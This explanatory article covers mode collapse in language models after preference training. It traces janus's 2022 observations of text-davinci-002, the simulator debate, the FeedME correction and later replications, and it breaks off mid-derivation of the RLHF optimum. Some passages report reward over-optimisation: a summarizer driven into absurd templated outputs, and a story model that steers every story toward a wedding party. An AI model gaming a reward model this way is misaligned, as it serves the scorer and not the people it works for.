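# Mode collapse after preference training: the 2022 simulator-theory observation and later measurements

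## Base models, preference training and the simulator view

A language model shows mode collapse when its outputs concentrate strongly on a few patterns even though many others would be acceptable. For example, a model asked twenty times for the opening of a short story may write nearly the same one each time. Users and researchers associate the problem with preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the responses that people or automated judges prefer.

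Much of the discussion began in 2022, when the pseudonymous researcher janus reported that an OpenAI model kept giving the same few answers with very high confidence. About two months earlier, janus had described language models as simulators of many possible authors and worlds. Readers concluded from the two that preference training replaces many simulated characters with one. Judging that conclusion requires knowing what a model's probabilities look like before preference training, and why anyone would expect them to be spread out.

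### From probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of a large body of text. At each step, it outputs the whole set of probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the model supplies no "best" word and that picking one is a separate decision.

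The software usually picks the next token by a random draw. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one, cut into pieces whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. The software adds the token the dart hits to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and draws again.

Suppose the text so far is "The storm tore the roof off the" and only four next tokens have non-negligible probability. The middle column below shows the model's own probabilities.

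| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| barn | 0.727 | 0.500 | 0.369 |
| house | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.261 |
| church | 0.045 | 0.125 | 0.185 |
| school | 0.045 | 0.125 | 0.185 |
| Entropy, in bits | 1.19 | 1.75 | 1.94 |

Temperature is a sampling setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which makes "barn" more likely, while a temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which makes it less likely. Close to zero, the software picks "barn" almost every time. Many services also discard the least probable tokens before drawing.

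Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Its value in bits is the negative of the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits, the maximum for four tokens, and a single certain token gives 0.

Small differences in token probability compound quickly over a whole answer. If the most likely token has probability 0.5 at each of ten steps, that ten-token sequence appears in about one sample in a thousand. For a ten-token answer to appear word for word in nine samples out of ten, each token needs a probability of about 0.99. So a model that keeps giving the same answer at temperature 1 puts nearly all its probability on a single token at almost every step.

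### Why log loss preserves uncertainty

During training, the model's score on each token is its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. (The average of this quantity is often called cross-entropy.) Suppose that in the training text "barn" follows this context half the time, "house" a quarter of the time, and "church" and "school" an eighth each. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 1.75 bits, which is the entropy of the text at that point and the lowest average loss possible. The sharpened column gives an average loss of 1.96 bits, because the loss is high whenever "church" or "school" comes next. The flattened column gives 1.81 bits.

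A scoring rule with this property is strictly proper, meaning that only the true distribution achieves the best expected score. Many natural-looking rules are not strictly proper. For example, if the model earned one point for naming the right token and zero otherwise, the best policy would be to say "barn" every time, and its answers would not reflect the other half of the data. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) gives the practical reason for choosing log loss, which is that it depends only on the probability of the text that occurred and so doesn't require a sum over every possible text.

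The same reasoning applies to whole responses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider taking all the outputs to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiplying their probabilities by a common factor, and rescaling. The loss changes at a rate equal to the gap between the model's total probability for those outputs and their actual share of the data. If the gap is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so a well-trained base model should not retain overconfidence that this simple adjustment could fix. This rules out crude, general overconfidence, but it does not guarantee that the model is calibrated at every level of confidence.

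According to janus's *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the consequence is that "the model's entropy should be as high as possible while fitting the data". Fitting the data matters because log loss penalizes too much uncertainty relative to the text as well as too little, so the flattened column in the example also scores worse than the honest one.

Real base models miss this target somewhat by having too much entropy. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reviews evidence that entropy per token matches log loss early in a generated text and then rises as the text gets longer. The model always continues real text in training, but it continues its own text when it generates, so its errors accumulate. A base model is therefore a slightly noisy reference point for judging how much variety later training removes.

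### Post-training in words

A base model continues text, which is often different from doing what someone asks. Scott Alexander recalls on his blog Astral Codex Ten that in early 2022 GPT responded poorly to the simple command to write a poem about trees. Developers address this with post-training, which is all training after the base model is finished.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on different text. The developer collects example responses from human writers or from the better outputs of other models, and trains the model to predict them. The model still learns to match a distribution of text, but a much narrower one.

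In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. The developer trains a reward model, a separate network that gives any response a single score, until it tends to score the preferred responses higher. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Training also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the language model moves away from the starting model and is scaled by a coefficient β.

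Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the starting model's probabilities as the baseline. RLHF and DPO are the two main forms of preference training. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that has to pass tests, developers can base the reward on that check instead of on human preferences. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

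*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) develops a theory of when a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers should match its accuracy. The theory applies to pretraining and SFT because both use log loss. It gives no reason to expect a match after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but it does not rule one out.

### The simulator view

On 2 September 2022 janus published an essay called "Simulators" on the forum LessWrong. Writers on AI risk had long sorted hypothetical AI systems into agents, which pursue goals, oracles, which answer questions, and genies, which carry out orders. Janus thought GPT fitted none of these. Alexander repeats an example from the essay in which a user asked GPT a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. This would be odd for an oracle but expected of a system that continues documents, since a document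 about a super-smart AI is likely to continue with a good answer.

Janus proposed distinguishing the simulator from its simulacra. The simulator is the trained model, a fixed rule that takes any text and gives probabilities for what comes next. Simulacra are the things that appear in the text as the model generates it, such as characters, authors, arguments or a computer printing a sorted list. The essay compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam. When the student fails, nobody says the laws of physics got the question wrong, and another student can pass under the same laws. On this view, a fact, goal or opinion in GPT's output belongs to the simulacrum that the prompt called up, and the same model can produce another simulacrum with the opposite goal.

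The essay matters for mode collapse mainly because it attributes variety between samples to the model's uncertainty about who is writing. A few lines of text leave most of their background open. The prompt "My father never spoke about the war until", for example, doesn't fix the war, the decade, or whether the writer is a novelist or a grieving daughter. A model that has learned its training text well must spread its probability over all of these possibilities, and sampling then settles them one at a time. If the next few tokens mention Korea, they become part of the context, and everything afterwards has to be consistent with Korea. Another run of the same prompt can produce a different war and a different author with a different past.

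The essay listed the effect of RLHF on such a model among its open questions. Alexander gave an answer soon after the release of ChatGPT, crediting the idea to the blogger nostalgebraist. He wrote that GPT can only simulate, and that human feedback had left it simulating one character, the "Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant". This strong form of the reading rested on an interpretation of ChatGPT's behaviour, not a measurement.

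Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reviewed the essay and called its core thesis wrong. He granted that a model would reach a perfect loss if it simulated the whole Earth, including the production of its own training data. But he argued that nothing like that is happening inside GPT-4, and he saw no reason why log loss in particular should produce something that works by stepping a system forward in time.

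Habryka drew on Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), which argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Some web pages print a hash, a string that is easy to compute from a text but very hard to reverse, followed by the text itself. A model reading from left to right would have to reverse the hash to predict the text. Simulating the person who made the page would not help, because that person computed the hash from the text. Yudkowsky concluded that GPTs are predictors, and neither imitators nor simulators. One commenter objected that the argument shows only that the training task is prediction, not what kind of thing training produces. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likewise warns against confusing levels of description. Alexander argues that people predict sense data in the same sense that models predict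 tokens.

Defenders of "Simulators" replied that Habryka had misidentified the simulation, which is the sampling process. Its state is the text, each step adds one token, and the model supplies the rule for moving from one state to the next. This description implies nothing about whether the network contains a hidden copy of the world or how it computes a single token. Habryka answered that the game-playing program AlphaZero would also count as a simulator under so loose a definition, and asked what the label helped anyone predict. The defenders replied that AlphaZero and base models are trained differently. AlphaZero learns to play winning moves, so it cannot take the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and continue in his style. A base model can continue in someone's style because it learns whatever regularities its data contain.

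By the end of the debate, the two sides were fairly close. One defender's rule of thumb was to predict a base model's output by working out which real-world process most likely produced the prompt and what text that process would produce next. Habryka agreed that the rule gives reasonable predictions, though he thought it did little more than restate the training task. The same defender accepted that it fails for models after RLHF. Habryka's opponents seem to be right about what the essay claimed, but he was right that some readers had drawn conclusions about the network's internals that the sampling picture doesn't support. Only the modest version of the simulator view is needed to discuss mode collapse, which concerns the spread of texts a model produces.

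### The term, and the models of 2022

The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), a mid-2010s method for producing images. A generator network makes images, a discriminator network tries to tell them from real ones, and the generator is trained on the discriminator's output. A mode is a peak in the distribution of the data. A generator that finds a few kinds of image that pass as real may produce only those. For example, one trained on handwritten digits may draw only some of the ten. Janus mentions an anime GAN that always posed its characters with their hands out of view, because hands are hard to draw convincingly. A model trained with log loss can't avoid difficult examples this way, because every real example to which it assigns low probability raises the loss.

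*Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, borrows the term from GANs to describe the loss of variety after RLHF or instruction-tuning. The analogy fits in that a reward model, like a discriminator, scores only what the generating model produces, so the model is not penalized when it stops giving a kind of answer. It is weaker because developers intend preference training to remove some of what a base model would write, such as abuse or rambling, whereas a GAN that omits part of its data has failed. A narrower range of answers therefore counts as collapse only if the lost answers were acceptable.

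Four OpenAI models recur in the early discussion. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) sets out how they are related:

- davinci is the original GPT-3 base model, with 175 billion parameters.
- code-davinci-002, which OpenAI released in 2022 for writing code, is the base model of the GPT-3.5 series.
- text-davinci-002 is an instruction-following model built on code-davinci-002, and the one in which janus noticed the repeated answers.
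- text-davinci-003 is its successor.

OpenAI withdrew davinci and the two text models on 4 January 2024, so outside researchers can no longer repeat the 2022 tests on the original models.

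## What was reported in 2022, and how it was corrected

In 2022, heavy users of OpenAI's models noticed and reported that the tuned ones repeated themselves, and only then looked for explanations. The most popular explanation was RLHF, but within two weeks of the main post it emerged that OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model in question.

### Sightings before November 2022

In an early example from 2020, OpenAI used RLHF to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. One version was trained too far to maximize the reward model's score, which researchers call over-optimization, and its summaries became absurd. They all followed one template, down to misspellings such as "postponees" and an apparently invented word, "thoghtwise". One ended "pls halp". Janus later reprinted some of the summaries in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the post that made the term "mode collapse" common in discussions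 of language models.

In June 2022 Megan Kinniment described a stranger case in *GPT-3 Catching Fish in Morse Code*. She asked text-davinci-002 to translate words and phrases into Morse code at temperature zero, with no worked examples in the prompt. The model could recite the Morse alphabet and translated "hello world" correctly, but many of its other translations spelled out mangled versions of "I CAUGHT THE FISH". For example, "spectrality" became "S CAUGHT THE FISH". The older text-davinci-001 did this even more. Kinniment guessed that an earlier version had learned to answer nearly every Morse request with a single phrase, and that the newer one had learned to modify it. A Morse translation has only one right answer, so the model lost no acceptable variety here. Kinniment also tested only instruction-following models, so her results don't show whether the base model did the same. Still,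 the tendency to produce a fixed string resembles what janus described five months later.

When janus published "Simulators" on 2 September 2022, there was already some evidence that tuned models could get stuck on a narrow range of outputs. Researchers at Anthropic had also reported in July that RLHF worsened a model's calibration. "Simulators" left open how RLHF would make a model diverge from accurate prediction of its training text, and it did not predict further narrowing of outputs.

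The closest the essay comes to an answer is a passing remark in its appendix, in the passage about the anime GAN that avoids drawing hands. janus noted that a model trained by reinforcement learning, like that GAN, controls which samples the judge sees. In hindsight, this is a good reason to expect less variety after RLHF, but janus did not draw that conclusion in the essay. A LessWrong reviewer later praised "Simulators" for accurately predicting quirks of ChatGPT and Bing, but janus had only asked about the narrowing of outputs, not predicted it.

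Later in September, Scott Alexander wrote up some of janus's findings in *Janus' GPT Wrangling*. He compared an older GPT-3 model with the newer one, which he called InstructGPT. Given the start of an answer about whether God exists, the older model produced something like a Facebook comment on theology, while the newer one was efficient and dull. The newer model also produced rebuttals to statements such as "Transformer language models are bad", but not when "are bad" was changed to "suck". Alexander noticed that the newer model seemed "colder" than the older one even at the same temperature.

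Alexander's clearest example was a request for a random number. The older model sometimes failed to give a proper answer, but it failed differently each time. The newer one almost always gave 63, and when it didn't, it usually gave 66. With different wording it would settle on another number. The newer model gave 63 a probability of 36%. At temperature 1 that should produce 63 in about one sample out of three, so "almost always" suggests a temperature below 1 or a short run of samples. Even 36% is far too high for one number in a random choice. Alexander pointed out that nobody had trained the model to say 63. He attributed the effect to human feedback, by which he meant rewarding good answers and punishing bad ones.

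### The probabilities janus recorded

Janus posted the fuller account on 8 November 2022. Conjecture, the AI alignment start-up where janus worked, also put the text on its website as *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). Janus called the post an "infodump" and had moved the planned sections on hypotheses and experiments to another draft, so most of it is observation. Some of the observations are measurements, because OpenAI's interface displayed the probability of each token at the time. Others come from reading a few samples, and one is a story janus heard from somebody else.

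The post opens with the question "are bugs real?" At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave very similar responses each time, to the effect that the question has no one answer. It assigned extremely high probability to most of the tokens, often above 99%. It gave almost the same reply to "Are AIs real?" The base model, davinci, gave much more varied responses to the bugs question.

A commenter who reran the bare question got a less extreme result. After an opening blank line, text-davinci-002 gave 38% to "Yes", usually followed by a plain statement that bugs are real. It gave 36% to "There", usually followed by a version of "there is no simple answer", and 12% to the first letter of "Bugs are real". Even if the remaining 14% all belonged to a single token, the entropy at this step would be about 1.8 bits, slightly more than in the earlier example of the storm and the barn. A second commenter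 also got 36% for "There" and said the post had led them to expect about 90%. With the added instruction to answer clearly and concisely, the model gave a straight answer more than 95% of the time.

The commenter who reran the question still agreed that the model's entropy was extremely low overall, and the figures from the rerun are compatible with janus's. The model's replies opened in different ways, but the text after each opening hardly varied. The evasive reply was not the most likely one for this wording, though a reader of the post could easily conclude that the model almost never gave any other.

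Janus first guessed that the tuning data contained careful, inclusive answers to controversial questions, and that the model had overlearned this pattern and applied it to a question that only looked controversial. Another commenter's test fits this guess. The model answered unambiguously that bananas, mammals and cows are real, so it did not apply the template to every question of the form "are X real?" Janus doubted the guess because the model also narrowed its answers in places where a learned template seemed unlikely.

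Random numbers were one such place, and a clearer example than the bugs, because every number is equally acceptable and the whole answer is a single token, so one set of probabilities shows the entire distribution. The prompt was a request for a random integer between 0 and 100, followed by the reply up to the point where the number should appear. A uniform choice would give each of the 101 integers about 1%. Davinci came fairly close to that but slightly favoured 42, while text-davinci-002 favoured 97 much more strongly. Ian McKenzie, who ran some of these experiments, plotted the probabilities of all 101 numbers for both models, and the shapes clearly differ.

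Janus tried many other prompts. The top choice of text-davinci-002 was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability from about 10% to 70%. Small changes in wording usually didn't change the top choice but reordered the numbers below it, while an entirely different prompt often changed the top choice. Saying explicitly in the prompt that the number should be random made both models' predictions more random.

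text-davinci-002 ranked the numbers in an order that seemed unrelated to davinci's, except that 42 was often near the top in both. Lowering the temperature never changes the order of the tokens. At a lower temperature, davinci would have settled on 42, so the tuning must have done more than sharpen davinci's probabilities. Strictly, the comparison should be with code-davinci-002, but janus reports in a footnote that code-davinci-002's random numbers were typically very similar to davinci's and just as unrelated to text-davinci-002's.

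A bias towards certain numbers might be the correct prediction when a prompt reads like a conversation between two people, because a good simulator should produce the sort of number a person would say, and people are poor at choosing randomly. Janus therefore wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. With these prompts, text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number. When a commenter repeated a test with a six-sided die, the model gave a six a probability of more than 73%, compared with 17% for a fair die. Janus described the result as a simulation of "a weighted die (that or a dishonest reporter)".

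Janus did get a relatively flat distribution from text-davinci-002 with one prompt, which had the model continue a Python interpreter session at the point where the interpreter was about to print a random integer. On this prompt, the model's probabilities were flatter than davinci's but less flat than code-davinci-002's. The effect was much weaker when janus put the same code inside a chat. So text-davinci-002 could still spread its probability over a hundred numbers, but whether it did depended on the kind of document it was continuing. Someone who held the simulator view would expect this of a model whose behaviour had changed mainly in conversation.

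### Endings that come back

The observation that first really intrigued janus came from greentexts, which are short stories in the style of the message board 4chan, with a ">" at the start of each line and a narrator usually called "anon". Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had become famous earlier in 2022 for saying that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and had hired a lawyer through him. Janus asked text-davinci-002 for a greentext told by the lawyer. In almost every story, anon, the lawyer, left soon after arriving. Janus then restarted the story from a slightly later point, and anon left again. The main difference was that the Google employee was now usually "disappointed" or "relieved", and once "crestfallen".

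Janus thought this much weirder than the reply about bugs. OpenAI's tuning data surely contained questions and careful answers, but it is hard to imagine that it contained many 4chan stories about chatbots seeking legal representation, let alone ones that end abruptly. Janus inferred that mode collapse itself carries over to prompts unlike any in the tuning data. The post, using terms from "Simulators", calls text-davinci-002 "not an engine for rendering consistent worlds anymore". The model looked to janus more like an agent with a goal, though janus added that it was unclear what this meant. Commenters including Gwern, Xuan and Jozdien soon developed the idea into explanations in which the model simulates a narrower range of authors or worlds.

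A few stories are thin evidence for this theory. Janus did not report how many samples ended with anon leaving, or the probability of that ending. One commenter noticed that the lawyer in these samples tends to admit to having been kidding, which leaves Lemoine little reasonable reaction but sadness and naturally ends the scene. Another commenter asked for "a long greentext" and got decent results at temperature 1.

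The post also introduced the idea of an attractor, a term from the study of dynamical systems. In a language model, an attractor is an ending or pattern to which the text returns even after someone changes its earlier words. Janus used it to separate what text-davinci-002 was doing from ordinary sampling at a low temperature. (Janus also tried raising the temperature, which did not bring the variety back.)

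Janus took the model's answer to a version of the bugs question at temperature zero, edited it by hand, deleted everything after the edit and let the model continue. The first edit changed one word near the beginning. The new answer made sense with the changed word and differed from the original for a while, but it still ended by leaving it to each individual to decide whether bugs are real. For the next edit, janus inserted a much odder idea, that some people believe in bugs because "they naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The final sentence was still word for word the same as in the original. It took several more edits to get a version that concluded that bugs are probably real. The model's confidence in the tokens of that version was as high as in all the others.

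Janus reported finding no comparable attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures, but did not say how long the search had been. The demonstration covers one question and a handful of edits. Because janus ran it at temperature zero, it also can't show how probable other endings were. It adds to the measurements by showing that the edited answers reach the same ending through different words, which the probabilities at any single step don't reveal.

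For some prompts, text-davinci-002 still produced varied text, much like a base model's. Collapse was most likely when the prompt was a question or an instruction, the format OpenAI had tuned the model on. It was also likely when earlier text could plausibly determine what came later. For instance, given a passage with a summary, the model tended to repeat the summary almost verbatim, which davinci did not do. The greentext fits neither pattern, as janus pointed out.

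Sometimes a few examples in the prompt were enough to avoid the problem. Riley Goodside had posted attempts to make GPT-3 describe the shapes of letters, and the descriptions were nonsense that reused the same rectangles and lines. Janus suspected from the style alone that the model was text-davinci-002. Given a few sample descriptions that each took a different approach, the model described further letters fairly well. Nobody showed that the tuning had hidden knowledge that the base model expressed freely. When a commenter put the question to the base model, davinci, the output was only more questions, as if the prompt were one item on a questionnaire.

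### Wedding parties, and what janus forecast

The most extreme example in the post is secondhand. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told janus that the company had accidentally over-optimized a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Wedding parties apparently scored highest, and every story the language model continued ended up at one. The plot usually got there by a reasonable route, but at least once the model ended the story it was given, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party.

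Janus introduced this story as "something like" what Christiano had said, and gave no samples or probabilities. Alexander had told the same story in September, but he got it from janus, so the two versions are not independent evidence. Christiano also said that the team had tried only prompts from a collection of fiction. The story is quite believable given the 2020 summarizer, whose outputs OpenAI published. But it is about a training run that went wrong, so it is little evidence of how much variety a model loses when RLHF goes as planned.

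Nearly all of the post's forecasts are in this passage. Janus noticed that text-davinci-002 had different attractors for different kinds of prompt, whereas the wedding party drew in every story. This suggested to janus that a model trained with RLHF may first acquire many separate attractors, which then merge into one as optimization against the reward model continues. Janus put forward three more predictions about the section break:

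- The model will abandon a story in this way more often when there is no short, plausible route from the prompt to a wedding.
- It will do so more often if OpenAI optimizes it further.
- Other over-optimized RLHF models will do similar things.

Janus saw the section break as a possible sign of power-seeking because it frees the model from the constraints of the earlier text. A commenter objected that training probably rewarded each story separately, in which case it would not have taught the model to value anything after a story ended. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate further.

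These forecasts are specific enough to be proved wrong, but they are about over-optimized models. None of them was a prediction that ordinary preference training would reduce variety, which janus treated as an observed fact by November. The simulator theory therefore did not predict mode collapse. Janus started with a theory of base models and an open question about tuned ones, then encountered the surprising loss of variety, and only afterwards explained it in the theory's terms.

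### The correction

The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". On 19 November, eleven days after publication, janus announced in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that several credible sources had said OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus shortened the title, added a correction at the top and left the rest unchanged, asking readers to replace "RLHF" with "mystery method" wherever the post discusses this model.

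The mistake was easy to make. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT describes RLHF in detail, and the company's documentation called text-davinci-002 an InstructGPT model. Only a side note in an OpenAI blog post revealed that the versions available to customers were trained with a "similar but slightly different" method that used the same human feedback data. Janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected. In the update, Janus apologizes for helping to spread the error and says that RLHF had seemed more likely because it appeared to explain the observed behaviour so well.

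Late in November OpenAI published an index of its models that named the method as FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that people wrote and on samples from OpenAI's models that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. The model OpenAI had trained with RLHF was the new text-davinci-003, which came out after both of janus's posts. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* draws the same distinction and adds that OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to raise its scores from the reward model.

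The correction shows that the old title's claim was wrong, at least for text-davinci-002. It also weakens janus's reasoning for attributing the behaviour to RLHF. Janus had argued that log loss favours well-spread probabilities, so such unfounded confidence had to come from a method that rewards outcomes. But FeedME uses log loss too, so text-davinci-002 learned to assign such high probability to 97 under the same kind of objective as pretraining.

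The correction also weakens the forecast about merging attractors. Janus had treated text-davinci-002 as an early stage of RLHF and the wedding-party model as a late stage. Since text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF, comparing the two gives no reason to think that attractors merge as RLHF continues. Christiano had also suggested a simpler explanation, that the two models differed because they were trained on different rewards.

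All of janus's observations of text-davinci-002's behaviour still stand. The summarizer and wedding party cases also stand, and because those did involve reward models, janus concluded that both RLHF and some other method can cause collapse. The LessWrong moderator who had selected the post for promotion wrote that they probably wouldn't have done so if they had known about the error.

The correction also leaves it unclear whether RLHF contributed indirectly to the collapse. Asked which models had produced the highly rated samples, Jan Leike of OpenAI said they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF and had collapsed, text-davinci-002 might have learned the collapse from their samples.

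Suppose the models that wrote the samples give an answer with probability p, and labelers give that answer full marks with probability r. The answer's share of the selected samples is then proportional to p times r. Labelers have no obvious reason to prefer 97 to 41 as a random number, so r should be about the same for both, and the selection should leave their relative proportions unchanged. If text-davinci-002 learned its tendency to answer 97 from such samples, the models that wrote them probably already had that tendency, or else there were so few samples that 97 came out ahead by chance. Or there may have been no such samples, and the model's confidence carried over from other tasks. Leike did not say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models, and without the training data outsiders could not tell these possibilities apart.

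FeedME is a difficult case for claims about preference training because it uses the supervised fine-tuning loss, but on model samples selected using human ratings. Human feedback may still have caused mode collapse in text-davinci-002 in some sense, but evidence that reinforcement learning causes it had to come from another model.

### The 2023 replication

Soon after text-davinci-003 was released, a commenter gave it janus's prompt for a random integer and found that its distribution was much closer to davinci's than to text-davinci-002's. The die-roll prompt was less informative, because text-davinci-003 put almost no probability on any number from one to six and a lot on placeholders such as "X".

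On 20 March 2023 researchers at Conjecture, where janus had done the original work, published a more systematic attempt, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. They defined mode collapse as a large rise in the model's confidence together with a fall in the entropy of its outputs. They then compared the random numbers of code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. (They had begun with davinci as the base model and added code-davinci-002 when commenters told them that it was the right one.)

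The researchers used five prompts. Two came from janus's post: the plain request for an integer, and a conversation in which a friendly AI assistant thinks of a number. Text-davinci-002 collapsed on both, but text-davinci-003 did not collapse to 97 on the plain request. A third prompt asked for a number "uniformly at random" between 1 and 100, and the base model had the lowest entropy of the three models. The researchers conceded that this result was weaker than they had hoped, because text-davinci-002 did not seem to be answering with a number in the range. The other two prompts imitated a Python session and a command line, each about to print a random number. All the models generally completed these with numbers from 1 to 100. Across all five prompts, the researchers did not find that the base model consistently had higher entropy than the tuned models.

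They could not calculate the entropies exactly because OpenAI's service reported the probabilities of only some of the tokens. Their charts instead show the maximum possible entropies, which assume that the unreported probability was spread as evenly as possible.

They also tried the greentext, this time on davinci. They gave it the story up to a point where, as far as they could tell, nobody had yet mentioned leaving, and sampled ten continuations at temperature 0.3. The narrator left in six, three got stuck repeating the same few lines, and one did something else. Most of the other examples from janus's post also led quickly to repetition, more often in the base model than in the tuned ones. The researchers concluded that janus had been too quick to infer from one model's responses that leaving was an unlikely continuation.

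This criticism is fair but limited. The test shows that the narrator's departure was already among davinci's most likely continuations, so tuning did not have to introduce it. It doesn't show that davinci would repeat it nearly every time at temperature 1, because at temperature 0.3 a token that is twice as likely as another becomes about ten times as likely. Janus was surprised both that the story took such an odd turn and that it took the same turn over and over, and the replication mostly explains the first.

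The researchers suggested that RLHF might cause less collapse than supervised fine-tuning because its KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to the starting model, and two distributions that are close enough by this measure must have similar entropies. Supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. They warned that the bound might be too loose to matter for real models. They also argued against the idea that text-davinci-002 collapsed because it was trained on samples from RLHF models. If text-davinci-003 didn't collapse, training another model on its samples wouldn't cause collapse, so something else in the training of text-davinci-002 was probably responsible. But text-davinci-003 came out later and can't have produced any samples used to train text-davinci-002, so the argument works only if the earlier RLHF models behaved like text-davinci-003.

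They described themselves as "confident but not certain". OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published after they wrote the post, showed poorer calibration after RLHF, and they added this to the post as counterevidence. They still maintained that the effect was less clear-cut than LessWrong readers believed, and that they knew of no strong argument why RLHF should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning.

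This seems right for the random numbers. The most famous symptom appeared in a model without RLHF but not in one that OpenAI had trained with RLHF. But five prompts about random numbers can't establish that RLHF preserves variety in general, and the next argument was about whether entropy was the right thing to measure.

### What token entropy can miss

Gwern replied that the replication had not convinced him. He thought janus might be "right for the wrong reasons", because janus had noticed something real but illustrated it with examples that were coincidental or hard to reproduce. In his own use, davinci gave the most varied output, followed by text-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 was clearly the least varied. He had recently spent a few hours generating waka, a form of Japanese verse. Text-davinci-002 changed topics easily and even switched to other forms, while text-davinci-003 produced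 no usable poems because everything it wrote sounded like a greeting card.

One of the researchers asked Gwern whether he thought both models collapse, but on different prompts. Gwern answered that text-davinci-002 also gives mediocre work by default, but that a suitable prompt or a few examples would get it to do something else much more easily, so he barely noticed the problem. This agrees with what janus had found with the Python session and the descriptions of letters. A test with one fixed prompt could therefore rank the two models differently from a test that lets the user adjust the prompt.

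More generally, Gwern argued that a set of texts can be highly repetitive without having low next-token entropy, which is what the replication measured. He compared this to a chess grandmaster playing a weak opponent. The grandmaster may have many equally good options at each move, all leading to the same victory. Similarly, the model in Christiano's anecdote may have had plenty of freedom at every token, with all kinds of odd incidents on the way to the wedding, and a chart of token entropies would not reveal the repeated ending.

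A made-up example shows how much average entropy per token can miss. Suppose a base model writes 300-token stories with an average entropy of 2 bits per token, or 600 bits per story, and the stories have eight equally likely kinds of ending. The ending accounts for 3 of the 600 bits, and the other 597 are the entropy that remains once the ending is known. If tuning makes every story end at a wedding party but leaves all the other variety unchanged, the total falls to 597 bits and the average to 1.99 bits per token. A reader would notice the change after three or four stories, but on a chart the drop would be too small to tell apart from noise.

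The objection doesn't apply to the random numbers, where the answer is one token and its entropy fully measures the spread. It matters a great deal for stories and poems, which were what Gwern cared about. For those, the replication had no measure beyond ten short samples from davinci. The objection also applies to the attractors, since janus's edited answers about bugs differed in wording but reached the same conclusion.

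Gwern suggested comparing whole samples by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Repetitive stories should then have similar embeddings even when their wording differs. The researcher who replied said they had never meant to call janus's results wrong, and agreed that the phenomenon was hard to measure. They had already tried OpenAI's embedding model on the completions, but had given up on it because it placed similar completions far apart.

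## Why training on preferences concentrates probability

The researchers who replicated janus's tests in 2023 said they knew of no strong argument that RLHF should reduce variety more than other fine-tuning does. One way to look for such an argument is to work out algebraically which distribution of responses maximizes RLHF's objective, the quantity that training is designed to increase. If that distribution is narrow, more successful training should produce a less varied model.

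### The objective and its optimum

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to a complete response y, π(y) the probability under the model in training, and r(y) the reward. (In practice developers usually start RLHF from a model that has already been through SFT, but the theory generally calls it the base or reference model.)

Without a KL penalty, training maximizes only the average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best possible model would then put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie exactly. Any probability on a lower-scoring response would reduce the average. This is true even if the reward model is perfect and training tries every possible response.

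The KL penalty is β times the KL divergence of π from π₀, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses drawn from the model in training. The objective is therefore the average, over those same responses, of

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

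Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is largest when π equals π\*. DPO has the same optimum.

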